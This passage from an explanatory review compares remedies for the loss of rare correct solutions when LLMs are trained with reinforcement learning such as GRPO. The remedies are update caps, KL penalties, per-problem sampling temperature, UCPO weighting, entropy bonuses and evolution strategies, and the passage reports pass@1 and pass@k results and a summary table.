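Restarting from the original model each round, as STaR does, keeps parameter changes from accumulating, but the new training data still come from the latest model. If that model has lost a solution, restarting can recover it only if the original model produces it or the developer has kept older examples. None of these studies compares restarting with continuing. Gu and colleagues continued from the current model, and their results at 32 attempts still improved in every round.

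Limiting the updates can protect rare choices. The cap in RAFT++ lets a token with a probability of 1 percent rise only to 1.2 percent on one batch. Xiong and colleagues raised that limit to 1.28 percent, which kept entropy steadier and improved the later stages of training on LLaMA. Bu and colleagues prove that rejecting easy problems and penalizing distance from the original model both help preserve rare methods in their simplified setting. With a Kullback-Leibler penalty, the best policy multiplies the original probabilities by a factor that depends only on the reward, so two solutions with equal reward keep the same relative probabilities.

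*Sampling temperature* controls how randomly a model picks tokens. A temperature of 2 turns a 60–40 choice into roughly 55–45. Oh and colleagues found that raising the temperature when using a trained model improves pass@k but lowers pass@1, because mistakes also become more likely. They instead set a separate temperature for each problem during training, higher where the model had mostly failed and lower where it had mostly succeeded. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on Sokoban and on FrozenLake, a game where the player crosses a grid without falling into holes. In Sokoban, their method raised GRPO's pass@128 from 55.3 to 72.5 percent and its pass@1 from 36.5 to 39.1 percent. Before training, the model's pass@128 was 76.6 percent, so the method recovered most of the loss.

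*Equal weight for correct solutions* addresses the bias directly. Lochab and colleagues' method, UCPO, gives rarer correct responses more weight and leaves the total weight on correct responses unchanged. With six samples of correct solution A and four of correct solution B, GRPO gives A 60 percent of that weight. UCPO at its usual setting gives A 58 percent, a small correction applied at every update. The method can't recover a solution that never appears in the samples, but unlike the noise in Tetris, it adds variety only among correct answers. An entropy bonus helped less. It rewards randomness in general, so it also spreads probability over wrong answers.

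Evolution strategies come closest to the Tetris method because they vary the model's parameters instead of its text. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests a version that makes 32 randomly altered copies of the model and scores their answers. It then moves the parameters by the average of the alterations, weighted by how far each copy's score is above or below the mean. This is nearly the update that PoWER used on the robot arm. The size of the random changes stays fixed, like the constant noise in Tetris, so the copies can't become so alike that the search stops exploring.

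With equal computation, GRPO improved accuracy on a single attempt (pass@1) more than evolution strategies did, but evolution strategies gave better results when the model had 32 attempts (pass@32). Llama-3.2-3B trained on GSM8K with evolution strategies averaged 80.4 percent at pass@32 over six benchmarks, compared with 77.0 percent with GRPO and 78.6 percent before training. On Qwen2.5-7B, however, evolution strategies slightly lowered average pass@1, from 60.1 to 59.6 percent.

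The table shows how much each remedy changed the results compared with ordinary GRPO, in percentage points. Each range covers the averages for different models or, for temperature, the two games.

| Remedy | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature set for each problem | +2.6 to +3.9 | +3.4 to +17.2 (k = 128) |
| Equal weight for correct solutions | −2.0 to +0.2 | +3.5 to +4.8 (k = 64) |
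| Entropy bonus | −2.7 to +0.6 | +0.2 to +2.1 (k = 64) |
| Evolution strategies | −3.0 to −1.2 | +0.9 to +3.4 (k = 32) |

The studies used different tasks and numbers of attempts, so the table can't be used to rank the remedies. The exception is UCPO and the entropy bonus, which were compared on the same models and benchmarks. Only the temperature method improved both measures in every comparison with GRPO, but the evidence for it comes from one model playing two small games.
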